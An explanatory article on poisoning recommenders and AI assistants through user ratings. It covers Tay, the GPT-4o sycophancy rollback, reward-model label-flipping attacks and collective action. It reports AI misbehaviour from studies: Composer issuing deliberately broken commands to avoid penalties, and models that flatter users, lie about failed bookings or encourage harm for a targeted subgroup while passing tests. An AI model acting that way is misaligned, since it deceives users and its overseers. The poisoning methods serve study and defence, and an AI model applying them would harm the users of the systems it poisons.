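# Fake users, from recommender systems to AI assistants: what attacks on recommenders show about poisoning models trained on user feedback

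## How recommenders and AI assistants learn from their users

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that uses the past behaviour of many people to predict which items a person will like. Netflix runs one for films, Amazon for goods and Spotify for songs. An AI assistant is a language model that a company offers to the public as a product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or the coding helper GitHub Copilot. Companies improve both partly with ratings from users, such as stars on a film, a thumbs up on an answer or a vote between two answers.

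Almost anyone can open an account and give ratings, including people who want to change what a system shows to others. Attackers have used fake accounts and false ratings against recommenders for more than twenty years. Feedback poisoning means giving false ratings to change how a system trained on them behaves for other users. Whether feedback poisoning works on assistants as it has on recommenders depends on how each system turns one person's rating into a change that other people notice.

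### Collaborative filtering

Most recommenders grew out of collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's taste from other people's ratings and needs no knowledge of the items. In a film recommender, the ratings form a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. Nearly all the cells are empty because nobody rates more than a small fraction of the catalogue, and the recommender has to predict the missing ratings.

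The older method predicts a user's rating from the ratings of similar users. Suppose Ana has not seen a film. The recommender compares her row with the rows of everyone who rated it, usually by a correlation over the films that both people rated, and keeps the closest matches. If Ben has a similarity of 0.9 to Ana and gave the film 5 stars, and Carla has a similarity of 0.6 and gave it 3, the prediction for Ana is the weighted average (0.9 × 5 + 0.6 × 3) / (0.9 + 0.6) = 4.2 stars. Real systems also correct for people who rate everything high. Ben's rating affects predictions only for people similar to him.

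Matrix factorization, which became popular during the Netflix Prize, a public contest that ran from 2006 to 2009, compresses the table instead. It gives every user a short list of numbers, called a vector, and every item a vector of the same length. The predicted rating is the product of the two:

predicted rating = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ

where the p's belong to the user and the q's to the item. With two numbers each, a user vector of (1.5, 0.5) and a film vector of (2, 2) give 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 stars. Nobody picks these numbers by hand. Training starts from random values and adjusts all the vectors to shrink the squared gap between predicted and actual ratings, with a penalty that keeps the vectors small. A new rating therefore moves the film's vector as well as the vector of the user who gave it, and because everyone's prediction for that film uses the film's vector, everyone's prediction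 shifts a little. Large platforms now mostly run neural networks that take in much more than ratings, though many of these still work with a vector for each user and a vector for each item.

### Tuning a language model on preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next word from a huge body of text. Its developer then trains it on examples of good answers. Next comes preference tuning, which trains the model on records of which answers people liked. These records are called preference data.

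The standard recipe begins with comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks one. From many such votes the developer fits a reward model, usually a second language model altered so that it puts out a single number, a score for an answer. The link between scores and votes is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

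P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the votes people cast as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 voters prefer A, the gap between the scores ends up near 1.

The formula has no term for who voted. A recommender stores a separate vector for each user and can give two people opposite predictions, whereas an ordinary reward model pools everyone's votes into one score for each answer, and all users get the assistant tuned on those scores. The reward model also scores answers nobody has rated, based on their similarity to rated answers, so a vote on one answer can change the scores of similar answers to other questions.

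Once the reward model exists, it rates responses in place of human voters. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The reward signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

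Two newer methods train the assistant without a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which draws on those two psychologists' work on how people weigh gains and losses, needs only single answers, each marked good or bad. A developer can therefore use KTO directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, without alternative answers to compare.

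### Explicit and implicit feedback

Recommenders and AI assistants both use explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is anything the user means as a judgement, such as stars, thumbs and votes. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which a company infers a judgement, such as clicking, watching a film to the end, keeping a line of suggested code, or having to rephrase a question.

Explicit feedback on assistants is scarce. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on the heart reactions that users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can leave on a reply. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. Implicit feedback comes with almost every use, but it needs interpreting. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to find remarks in real chats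 that serve as feedback, such as a repeated request or a correction. A second model judged that only 47.9% of these remarks should apply to everyone asking the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is expressing a personal preference, so an assistant should not learn from this to make all pasta vegan.

The useful half of the feedback helped models correct their answers. When a large model revised its faulty answers, it fixed the problem in 89% of cases if it saw the user's remark and 70% if it didn't. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. But in cases where only the revision made with the remark fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. A company that used another model to judge whether user feedback was right would risk discarding honest corrections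 along with false ones.

### Which assistants learn from their users

Privacy terms state what a company may do with ratings. Fewer documents state what a company has done, and these are the better evidence.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 2025, says that the company teaches its models partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback on ChatGPT's responses. Days later, OpenAI added that the April GPT-4o update, which it had withdrawn for flattering users, had included a new reward signal built from this feedback. In the October 2026 edition of its short model reports, Anthropic (2026) lists user data from feedback among the material on which it trained Claude Haiku 5.5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it says only that the training mix "may also include" such data.

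Much of the other available information describes what companies may use for training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individuals' ChatGPT and Codex conversations unless they opt out. If someone who has opted out gives a thumbs rating, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation attached to it. The rule for Claude is similar. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a choice about training on consumer chats and coding sessions. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), written for Claude Opus 5, lists thumbs feedback and a user's general permission as separate grounds for using a chat in training, so a rating doesn't require the general permission. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, when a user who has switched off activity saving submits feedback, Google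 receives up to the last 24 hours of chats as context and may use the material to develop its machine-learning technologies. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* gives learning from an aggregated set of thumbs ratings as an example of what the company planned for its consumer Copilot.

Users can thus add data to the training pool by rating a response, even when other routes are closed, and they choose that data because the conversation is sent with the rating. This option is mostly limited to private individuals. OpenAI excludes its business customers and API users by default, and Anthropic's consumer terms don't cover its commercial products. Those terms do cover free accounts, which cost an attacker the least to open.

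### Coding assistants

Coding assistants are the AI assistants most like recommenders, because programmers constantly accept or reject their suggestions. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trains on those decisions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In the paper's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so a model that maximizes this reward learns to show a suggestion only when it expects p to exceed 25%. The real reward is more complicated, but this kind of training produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, in relative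 terms.

The method works only on fresh data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release new versions constantly. One round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. The company later applied a similar approach to Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. They acknowledge that a model trained this way tends to exploit loopholes. For example, Composer learned to issue a deliberately broken command on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded such cases instead of penalizing them. They argue that real users who want to get work done will not tolerate cheating for long. That may well be true, but it gives no protection against accounts whose owners are not trying to get work done.

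GitHub started using customers' data in stages. For a Copilot feature that suggests the next edit, it recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers and then had a large reasoning model grade the suggestions. It used customers' behaviour at the end, in A/B tests, which give different versions to random groups of users and compare the results. None of the nearly thirty candidates GitHub tested over one summer did well enough to release, but a later one did. Feedback from outsiders can therefore determine which model a company releases even when none of it enters the training data. In 2026, GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train on data from individual Copilot accounts unless their owners opted out. That data includes outputs that the user accepted or modified, and thumbs ratings. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) confirms that enterprise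 accounts are excluded.

### How often, and how much nobody says

Updating a model every few hours, as Cursor does, is unusual. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year to May 2025. Meta's BlenderBot 3, an earlier public experiment, was not meant to learn live either. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Shuster, Xu and colleagues planned to retrain the chatbot on its conversations in successive large batches, and they expected some users to be hostile. Slow updates give a provider time to inspect the data, but the time between the latest data and a model's release can still be short. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, dates the latest training data to 6 August 2026 and the model's release to 3 September, though it does not specify whether any of that late data came from users.

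The same summary confirms that OpenAI used data from its other products, possibly including ChatGPT and Codex interactions, but does not mention ratings. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives no detail on ratings either. For the main commercial assistants, outsiders do not know how many user ratings enter training, how heavily they are weighted against other reward signals, what fraction the company discards as suspect, or whether it limits how many it accepts from one account. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker of these EU disclosures, lists models for which its compilers could find no summary, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Terra and several of Google's Gemini models.

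### The path of one rating

When a user gives an item five stars, the recommender stores the rating in a table of users and items. The provider can reject the rating before storing it, for example by accepting ratings only from buyers. It can also search the table for suspicious profiles and delete them before the next training run. In training, the rating helps to set the item's vector, which moves the item up or down in other users' lists. The provider's last chance to catch a fake rating is to notice an odd jump in those lists.

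Meta's experiment is the best-documented example of how user feedback enters an assistant's training. A user presses on a reply and leaves a heart. Han and colleagues store that reply, with up to ten turns of the conversation before it, in a set of one million examples. They oversampled replies with hearts until these made up 10% of the set, so a false heart would have been one of roughly 100,000 positive examples, a small number for a product of that size. A filter would fit naturally at this stage, but they largely did without one. They had tried a light safety classifier, because users seldom reward even a proper refusal, but it barely helped. They kept the adversarial examples and relied on a separate safety reward as a counterweight.

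The reward model trained on this set predicts the chance that a reply will get a heart. During tuning, the assistant wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one that scored best. In the score, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3 and the heart prediction either 0.1 or 0.3. A provider can also use these weights to limit the influence of users' ratings. In live A/B tests, with at least a million prompts for each version, the lower heart weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the higher one by 28%. The assistant's tone grew bubblier, and when hearts had too much weight, it began using repetitive, affectionate goodbyes.

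Feedback reaches the model faster in Cursor. When a programmer accepts a suggestion, the editor records the keystroke, the training system converts it to a reward, and the model changes within hours. Jackson and colleagues mention that Composer goes through automatic tests before each release, which can stop a version that has become worse at programming. OpenAI's checks before a ChatGPT release are broader and include safety evaluations, hands-on testing by experts and a small A/B test. All of these checks examine the finished model, not the user feedback it was trained on.

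Some filters also have to run early, because some providers separate feedback from users' accounts. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company separates feedback from the user's ID before using it. Google keeps feedback disconnected from the account after specially trained staff have reviewed it, and Microsoft promised to remove account and device identifiers before training. These measures protect privacy, but a provider that wants to know whether a thousand ratings came from a thousand people or from one has to check before removing the identifiers, or keep an anonymous marker that still groups the ratings by account.

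## What counts as poisoning a system through feedback

Feedback poisoning meets three conditions. The ratings are false (they don't express what the rater thinks) or coordinated (several accounts follow a common plan), the people behind them intend to change how the system behaves, and the change reaches other users. These conditions distinguish poisoning from the many wrong ratings that are innocent, as when people press the wrong button, misjudge an answer or rate a film they half watched.

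The usual definition of poisoning in computer security is broader. MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, covers any tampering with a dataset or its labels that embeds a vulnerability in the model. This includes planting text on web pages, which involves no ratings. Feedback poisoning uses only ratings, and the attacker may just want more listeners for a song.

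### Spam reports and app ratings

Gmail users can correct the spam filter by marking a message "not spam", and the filter learns from their corrections. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview of threats seen at Google, reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly abused this by marking huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Google recorded at least four large attempts to mislead the filter this way between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

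The filter learns which features distinguish spam from wanted mail, such as a sender's address, a phrase or a link. If thousands of accounts falsely report a spammer's messages as legitimate in order to retrain the filter, it learns to treat the features of those messages as less suspicious. The spammer's next mailing can then reach the inboxes of people who never reported anything. However, Bursztein describes the four episodes as attempts and gives no figure for how much extra spam got through.

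An earlier experiment suggests that an attacker may need to control very little of a simple spam filter's training data. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes, an open-source filter, useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. In a more focused attack, they stopped a victim from receiving particular emails. Gmail would be harder to mislead because, as Bursztein explains, it combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations.

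Bursztein also describes how users of the message board 4chan tried to lower the CNN app's ranking in 2017 by coordinating thousands of one-star ratings in Google's and Apple's app stores. A lower ranking would affect everyone who browsed the stores. This was feedback poisoning if the stores ranked apps with a model trained on the ratings, because the model would keep the effect until somebody retrained it. If the stores only averaged the stars, deleting the false ratings would repair the damage at once.

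Intent can be hard to establish from the ratings alone, because the person who seems to benefit from false ratings may have had nothing to do with them. Bursztein saw many cases in which attackers gave fake likes to other people's legitimate content, either to hide their activity or to get an innocent person punished.

### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter and two messaging apps. Within hours Tay was posting racist messages and Holocaust denial, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Many people have since cited Tay as a chatbot that users corrupted by teaching it bad things. Microsoft encouraged this reading by saying that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Ingram, 2016).

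Most of the offensive messages had a simpler cause, which was that users dictated them to Tay. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). A discussion of Tay opened on 4chan at 11:00, and for several hours its members baited the chatbot more or less at random, without corrupting it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat any text that followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions on 4chan. The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer analysed tens of thousands of Tay's tweets in *Repeat After Me* (flyingpenguin, 2016) and concluded that users had dictated almost all the objectionable ones. After dictating a message, people circulated screenshots that showed only Tay's half of the exchange.

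Dictation of this kind leaves the chatbot unchanged. Tay would count as poisoned only if it had later repeated the dictated words in conversations with other people. Thomas first wrote that it had, but withdrew the claim after looking for examples and finding none. He also thought that "repeat after me" was a fixed rule left in by developers, but this is an informed guess, since he had no access to Tay's code.

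Tay made some of its offensive remarks without being told to repeat them. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, Tay had absorbed the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted. For example, when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas saw the same reply as an ordinary failure of a program that combines phrases from a large body of text. Either explanation is possible, since "Hitler" could have come from that day's trolls or from the text Microsoft started with. MITRE's record of the case, reproduced by PromptRiskDB, supports the first explanation, describing the "repeat after me" function as the way the attackers skewed Tay's data. Thomas had looked for that link and could not find it.

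Tay's design allowed some carry-over from what users wrote to what it said. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) that Tay incorporated users' text into both personal replies and public tweets. He thought "learning" was a generous word for recording, slicing and reassembling strings of words. Microsoft also planned for Tay to record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people, according to Fortune (2016). That tailoring would have mostly affected what Tay said to the trolls themselves.

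The evidence therefore suggests that trolls dictated most of Tay's worst messages, though only someone with Microsoft's logs could determine where the few others came from. Either way, Tay is a weak precedent for feedback poisoning, because the trolls supplied text and didn't rate anything.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, shows more clearly what ratings can do. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring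 the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI believes that the update's new thumbs signal and several other changes, including ones to ChatGPT's memory and the freshness of its data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A signal can lose influence even if nobody alters it. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If thumbs make up 20% of the total score, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.64, and training makes flattery more likely. These numbers are invented. OpenAI has not published the real ones or isolated the effect of the thumbs signal. It says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and so probably amplified the shift.

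OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but a small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI sided with the users. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and on votes between answers, so a model trained to earn approval was likely to do well on it. OpenAI later called the decision to release wrong, said it would add sycophancy tests and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

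As far as anyone has reported, the ratings came from ordinary users who meant them, not from an attacker. The episode is good evidence that ratings can help change a deployed model and that the change can pass a leading company's checks, but not that an outsider can choose the change. The ratings moved GPT-4o towards flattery because many honest users liked it. An attacker would have to produce similar agreement with far fewer accounts, perhaps on a subject that few other people rate.

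### Models that learn to influence their raters

Training on ratings can also lead a model to manipulate the people who give them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and used a second language model to simulate users and rate the replies. They trained the first model on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations with a version of KTO, then repeated the process with the new model.

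They chose four settings in which a bad answer might please:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for a harmful plan, and the trained model encouraged them to use drugs or commit violence.
- In a booking service, the booking tool failed out of the user's sight, and the trained model claimed that it had made the booking.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, the trained model left out the risks.
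- On political questions, it agreed strongly with the user's opinion, however extreme.

The original model almost always behaved well in most of these settings. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In a further test, Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users reward encouragement. Even when these were 2% of all users, the trained model encouraged them and gave everyone else proper advice, using cues in how users described themselves to tell the groups apart. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, because nothing in the tests triggered the harmful behaviour.

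Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Safety examples made little difference to the therapy model's behavior, even when they formed up to 75% of the training data, but they improved its test scores, which made it look safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking service the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them.

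The simulated users had no plan to change the model, so this isn't feedback poisoning. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue triggers, and note that it arose without an attacker. They name deliberate feedback poisoning as one possible source of bad ratings but did not test it. Their result suggests that if fake accounts all posed as the same kind of person, the model might learn to treat real users of that kind in the way the accounts had rewarded, and tests on average users might not reveal it. This would probably be harder with real ratings, which are sparser and less consistent than those from users simulated by a language model.

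Williams and colleagues also raise the possibility that someone could train an assistant, for instance through its memory function, to behave harmfully only with that person. This would be deliberate but would not affect other users.

### Sincere users who coordinate

Ordinary users can also agree to change the data they supply so that the trained system treats them or their cause better. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action, and they call the group of users the collective. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) gave it a mathematical theory.

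One strategy, explained in *Performative Prediction* (2023), is to plant a signal. Members put a rare feature into their data, such as a subtle change in the text of a résumé, and give all these examples the label they want. Let α be the collective's share of the training data and ξ the fraction of everyone else's data that happens to contain the same feature. Consider an ideal learner that predicts whichever label is most common among similar examples. Even if all the outsiders' examples carry one other label, the collective wins when

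α > (1 − α)ξ

Suppose the collective supplies 0.1% of the data and the feature occurs in one of every 100,000 ordinary examples. Among examples with the feature, the collective's outnumber the ordinary ones by about 100 to 1. A small group can therefore control predictions if its feature is rare enough, but only where that feature appears.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on tens of thousands of résumés from a platform for freelancers, using a language model that classified people's skills. Over more than 2,000 training runs, the results closely matched the predictions, and very small collectives gained significant control. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), Karan, Vincent and colleagues extended the résumé experiment to two groups acting at once. Each group planted its own signal and tried to get résumés with that signal classified under a job category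 it had chosen. All such strategies depend on the platform training on the altered data, and, as *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) points out, users may not control whether it does.

Recommenders offer a case closer to ratings. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested whether fans could promote a little-known artist by adding one of the artist's songs to their own playlists. They took a recommender that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to all its users and trained it on a public dataset of a million Spotify playlists. The recommender learns which songs tend to follow others and suggests songs to continue a playlist. Each simulated fan could only insert the song and make no other changes, so that the playlist remained pleasant to listen to.

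They measured success by amplification:

amplification = (S(α) − S(0)) / α

Here α is the share of training playlists that the fans changed, and S(α) is the share of other playlists for which the recommender then suggested the song. S(0) is that share when the fans change no playlists, which is zero for a new song. An amplification of 1 means the song's share of recommendations matches its share of the training data.

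The song's position mattered most when the group of fans was small. When fans with 0.02% of the playlists, roughly 200, inserted the song at random, the recommender never suggested it. When they placed it directly after the rarest song in each playlist, amplification averaged 22.8, so the recommender suggested it for about 0.46% of other playlists. Few other playlists contain the rare song, so the recommender has little competing evidence about what should follow it. With 0.2% of the playlists, random insertion gave an amplification of 4.3 and careful placement 10.7. Larger groups did better by placing the song just before popular ones, reaching an amplification of 10 with 2% of the playlists.

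Baumann and Mendler-Dünner distinguish their strategy from attacks that inject fake profiles. The fans who promote a song are real people using their own accounts, and the quality of recommendations barely drops. Even when the fans controlled more than 3% of the playlists, the promoted song displaced a relevant one in fewer than 15% of the cases where it appeared. The displaced songs ranged across all levels of popularity, and there was no sign that any one artist lost the most. The fans also have a grievance, because 10% of artists received 80% of all recommendations in the same system.

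The case for calling it an attack starts with where the fans place the song. A fan who adds a favourite song to a playlist is giving an honest rating. But the recommender also treats the playlist's order as evidence of what people like to hear next, and the fans chose that order to influence the recommender. That part of the feedback is false, and it was the part that worked. Inserting the song at a random position is closer to plain support for an artist, but it achieved nothing for the smallest groups. The method also gives other listeners suggestions that somebody else has arranged. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that one person with many playlists could use it for private gain, and that popular artists could use it to become more dominant.

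On balance, the strategy is feedback poisoning, even if the fans' cause is sympathetic. Whether to call it an attack is a moral judgement about the fans' aims and the harm to others, which was small in the experiment. The playlists in the experiment, which Spotify listeners made between 2010 and 2017, showed no sign that anyone had used the method. But *Sync or Sink* (2025) cites a study of how millions of fans coordinate actions aimed at algorithms. Such fans use real accounts, so a provider that searched for fake ones would not find them.

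### The record of attacks on assistants' ratings

None of these cases is a deliberate attack on a deployed assistant through its ratings. The spammers attacked a filter, Tay's users dictated text to it, and no outsider steered GPT-4o. Meta planned for trolls when it opened BlenderBot 3 to the public, but that doesn't show that an attack happened. These cases are too few to establish whether anyone had attacked a deployed assistant through its ratings by December 2026.

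Tay also appears among the data poisoning incidents in MITRE's catalogue, as reproduced by PromptRiskDB. An entry from 2020 is another case of poisoning without ratings, this time through files submitted to VirusTotal, a service where people share suspicious files. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Somebody had used a tool to turn one program into many variants and had submitted them within a short time. Some of the variants could not run but still received the family's label.

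McAfee's researchers could trace the variants to a common origin because they could inspect the files, which shared much of their code and had the same creation time. Outsiders can't inspect the ratings users give ChatGPT or Claude, so only the company that receives them could see an unusual run. Users would at most notice a change in the assistant's answers, and they couldn't tell whether an attack or an ordinary side effect of training had caused it.

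## The argument from recommenders to assistants

Without a confirmed attack on an assistant's ratings, the case for expecting one rests on the history of recommenders. The argument has four premises:

1. Anyone can open accounts and give ratings, and nobody can check a preference against a fact.
2. A small minority of false ratings changes what other users see.
3. The attacker gains more than the attack costs.
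4. Fake users can pass as real ones.

If all four hold, companies that train assistants on ratings should expect the attacks that recommenders have had.

If premise 2 is false, an attack achieves nothing. If premise 3 is false, only people who act out of conviction or for fun will attack, as Tay's trolls did. If premise 4 is false, the provider can delete the false ratings before training. To attempt an attack, however, someone only has to believe that false ratings work and make money, as the spammers who targeted Gmail's filter presumably did.

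The following sections test premises 2 to 4. Premise 1 depends mainly on providers' account rules and on what kind of thing a preference is.

### Who can rate, and what a provider can check

AI assistants are easy to access. According to OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page*, people in supported countries can use ChatGPT without an account, though some have to log in depending on their location or network. The page does not specify whether signed-out visitors can rate answers. OpenAI also advises people to keep separate accounts for personal use and work, so it can hardly treat a second account as a sign of fraud. An online shop can make each fake rating cost at least one purchase by accepting ratings only from buyers, but an attacker can become a genuine user of a free assistant just by asking a question.

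Some ratings from business accounts can enter training too. Anthropic does not train on its commercial customers' chats by default, but it may train on a conversation if an employee presses the thumbs button. Owners of team and enterprise plans can switch the button off. Business accounts cost money, so they are less useful to an attacker who needs thousands of them.

Identity checks could undermine premise 1. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check that requires a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. Users may be asked for this when they open certain features or during routine platform checks. However, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a company spokesman said that the policy, due to take effect on 8 July, concerned a small subset of users whose accounts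 Anthropic had flagged but not banned.

OpenAI's checks also have other purposes. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese report from June 2026, describes software that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is a minor. Users it flags face restrictions until they verify their identity. Since April 2025, developers have had to show identity documents to use OpenAI's advanced models, and one document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. A similar limit on accounts that give ratings would make large numbers of fake accounts much more expensive, but neither company has announced one.

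The second half of premise 1 is true of only some ratings. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that a preference has no correct value to compare it with. Even a person who reads every vote can't reliably pick out the false ones, because a strange vote may reflect the voter's real taste. This applies fully to ratings of an answer's tone, or of which of two decent vacuum cleaners an assistant should recommend. It applies less to ratings of code, which a provider can run, and of factual claims, which it can look up. Even with these checks, a provider would discard some honest ratings, since the AI judge in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study often failed to recognise useful corrections.

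Some preference data comes from sources more open than any assistant. *Best-of-Venom* (2024), a study of poisoned preference data, used a dataset of 349,000 training pairs on 39,000 prompts, extracted from the upvotes and downvotes of an online community. An attacker could vote in such a community long before a developer collects the data, and would be voting on a fixed set of posts, much like a recommender's catalogue.

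### One calculation for products and answers

Suppose 100 honest people compare A with B, and 60 of them prefer A. An attacker wants B to win and adds false votes for it. Twenty false votes produce a tie at 60 each, and the 21st puts B ahead by 61 to 60. The sum is the same whether A and B are kettles in a shop or answers from ChatGPT. If h honest people vote and a share p of them prefers A, the attacker needs more than

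h(2p − 1)

false votes. If the honest vote splits 51 to 49, three are enough. If it splits 95 to 5, the attacker needs 91. With 1,000 honest voters and the original 60% for A, the number rises to 201. But if only five people have voted, three for A and two for B, two false votes reverse the result. Obscure items and answers are therefore the cheapest targets.

The 21 false votes are 17% of the 121 votes on this pair, which is not a small minority. But if the provider trains on a million votes about all sorts of things, they are about 0.002% of the total. Premise 2 is much more plausible when "small" means small relative to the whole dataset.

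A ranked list puts B first however small its lead, but a reward model's scores reflect the size of the lead. A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a lead of 0.41 points on the honest votes and B a lead of only 0.02 after the attack. Training on the post-attack scores would barely favour B, although it would no longer favour A. The attacker would need 50 false votes to give B the lead that A had.

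Real systems also generalise from each vote to similar cases, so counting votes alone doesn't predict the outcome. Research on recommenders and research on reward models describe this problem in the same way. *SemanticShield* (2025), a paper on detecting fake users in recommenders, defines an attack as two nested optimisations. In the inner one, the recommender trains on real and fake users' data together to find the vectors that fit best. In the outer one, the attacker looks for the fake data that will lift the target highest after that training. Wu and colleagues set up the same nested problem for a reward model, except that their attacker alters existing votes.

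### Label flipping in four kinds of data

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker can reverse a limited number of preference labels, so that the loser of a comparison becomes the winner, but cannot change the things compared. The aim is to promote or demote a target outcome. Wu and colleagues suggest that someone could do this by creating fake accounts, bribing hired annotators, or infecting users' devices with software that submits false votes. They deliberately chose hard targets, trying to promote the outcome that an unpoisoned reward model scored lowest and demote the one it scored highest.

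Wu and colleagues tried two families of attack. The gradient-based family treats each label as a number that can take any value between "A wins" and "B wins". It calculates how a small change in each label would change the target's score after retraining, then flips the labels with the largest effect. The result of training depends on its random starting values, so the method averages over several starts. The calculation becomes impractical for large models, and they did not run it on the language model.

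The rank-by-distance attacks are simpler than the gradient-based ones. To promote a target, the attacker finds comparisons in which the loser closely resembles the target and relabels the loser as the winner. The reward model then learns that things like the target tend to win. To demote a target, the attacker reverses comparisons won by things that resemble it. Resemblance can mean similar raw features, a similar internal representation in the model, or a similar score from an unpoisoned reward model. The rank-by-distance attacks often performed as well as the gradient-based ones and sometimes clearly better.

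The best promotion attacks achieved these success rates:

| Data | Labels flipped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model safety | 0.3% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | 1% | 60–70% |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | 5% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, linear model | 10% | 100% |
| Simulated robot, Hopper | 5% | over 60% |
| Simulated robot, Hopper | 10% | about 90% |
| Simulated robots, Reacher and Walker | 10% | just over 50% |
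| Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% |

The language-model data was 30,000 pairs of answers, labeled for which was less harmful, so 0.3% is roughly 90 labels. Demotion worked equally well on this data. Wu and colleagues attribute the result largely to repetition in the dataset. It draws on a limited set of prompts and responses, so many comparisons contain something close to the target, and flipping their labels has a strong effect. They ran this experiment only once because it required so much computation, but ran the others five times each.

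The poisoning also affected language models tuned with the reward model. Before the attack, such a model chose a randomly selected target response less than 1% of the time. It chose that response 93% of the time when 1% of labels were flipped, and 99% of the time when 5% were flipped. In most settings the reward model's general accuracy fell only slightly, so a routine accuracy test would probably have missed the attack.

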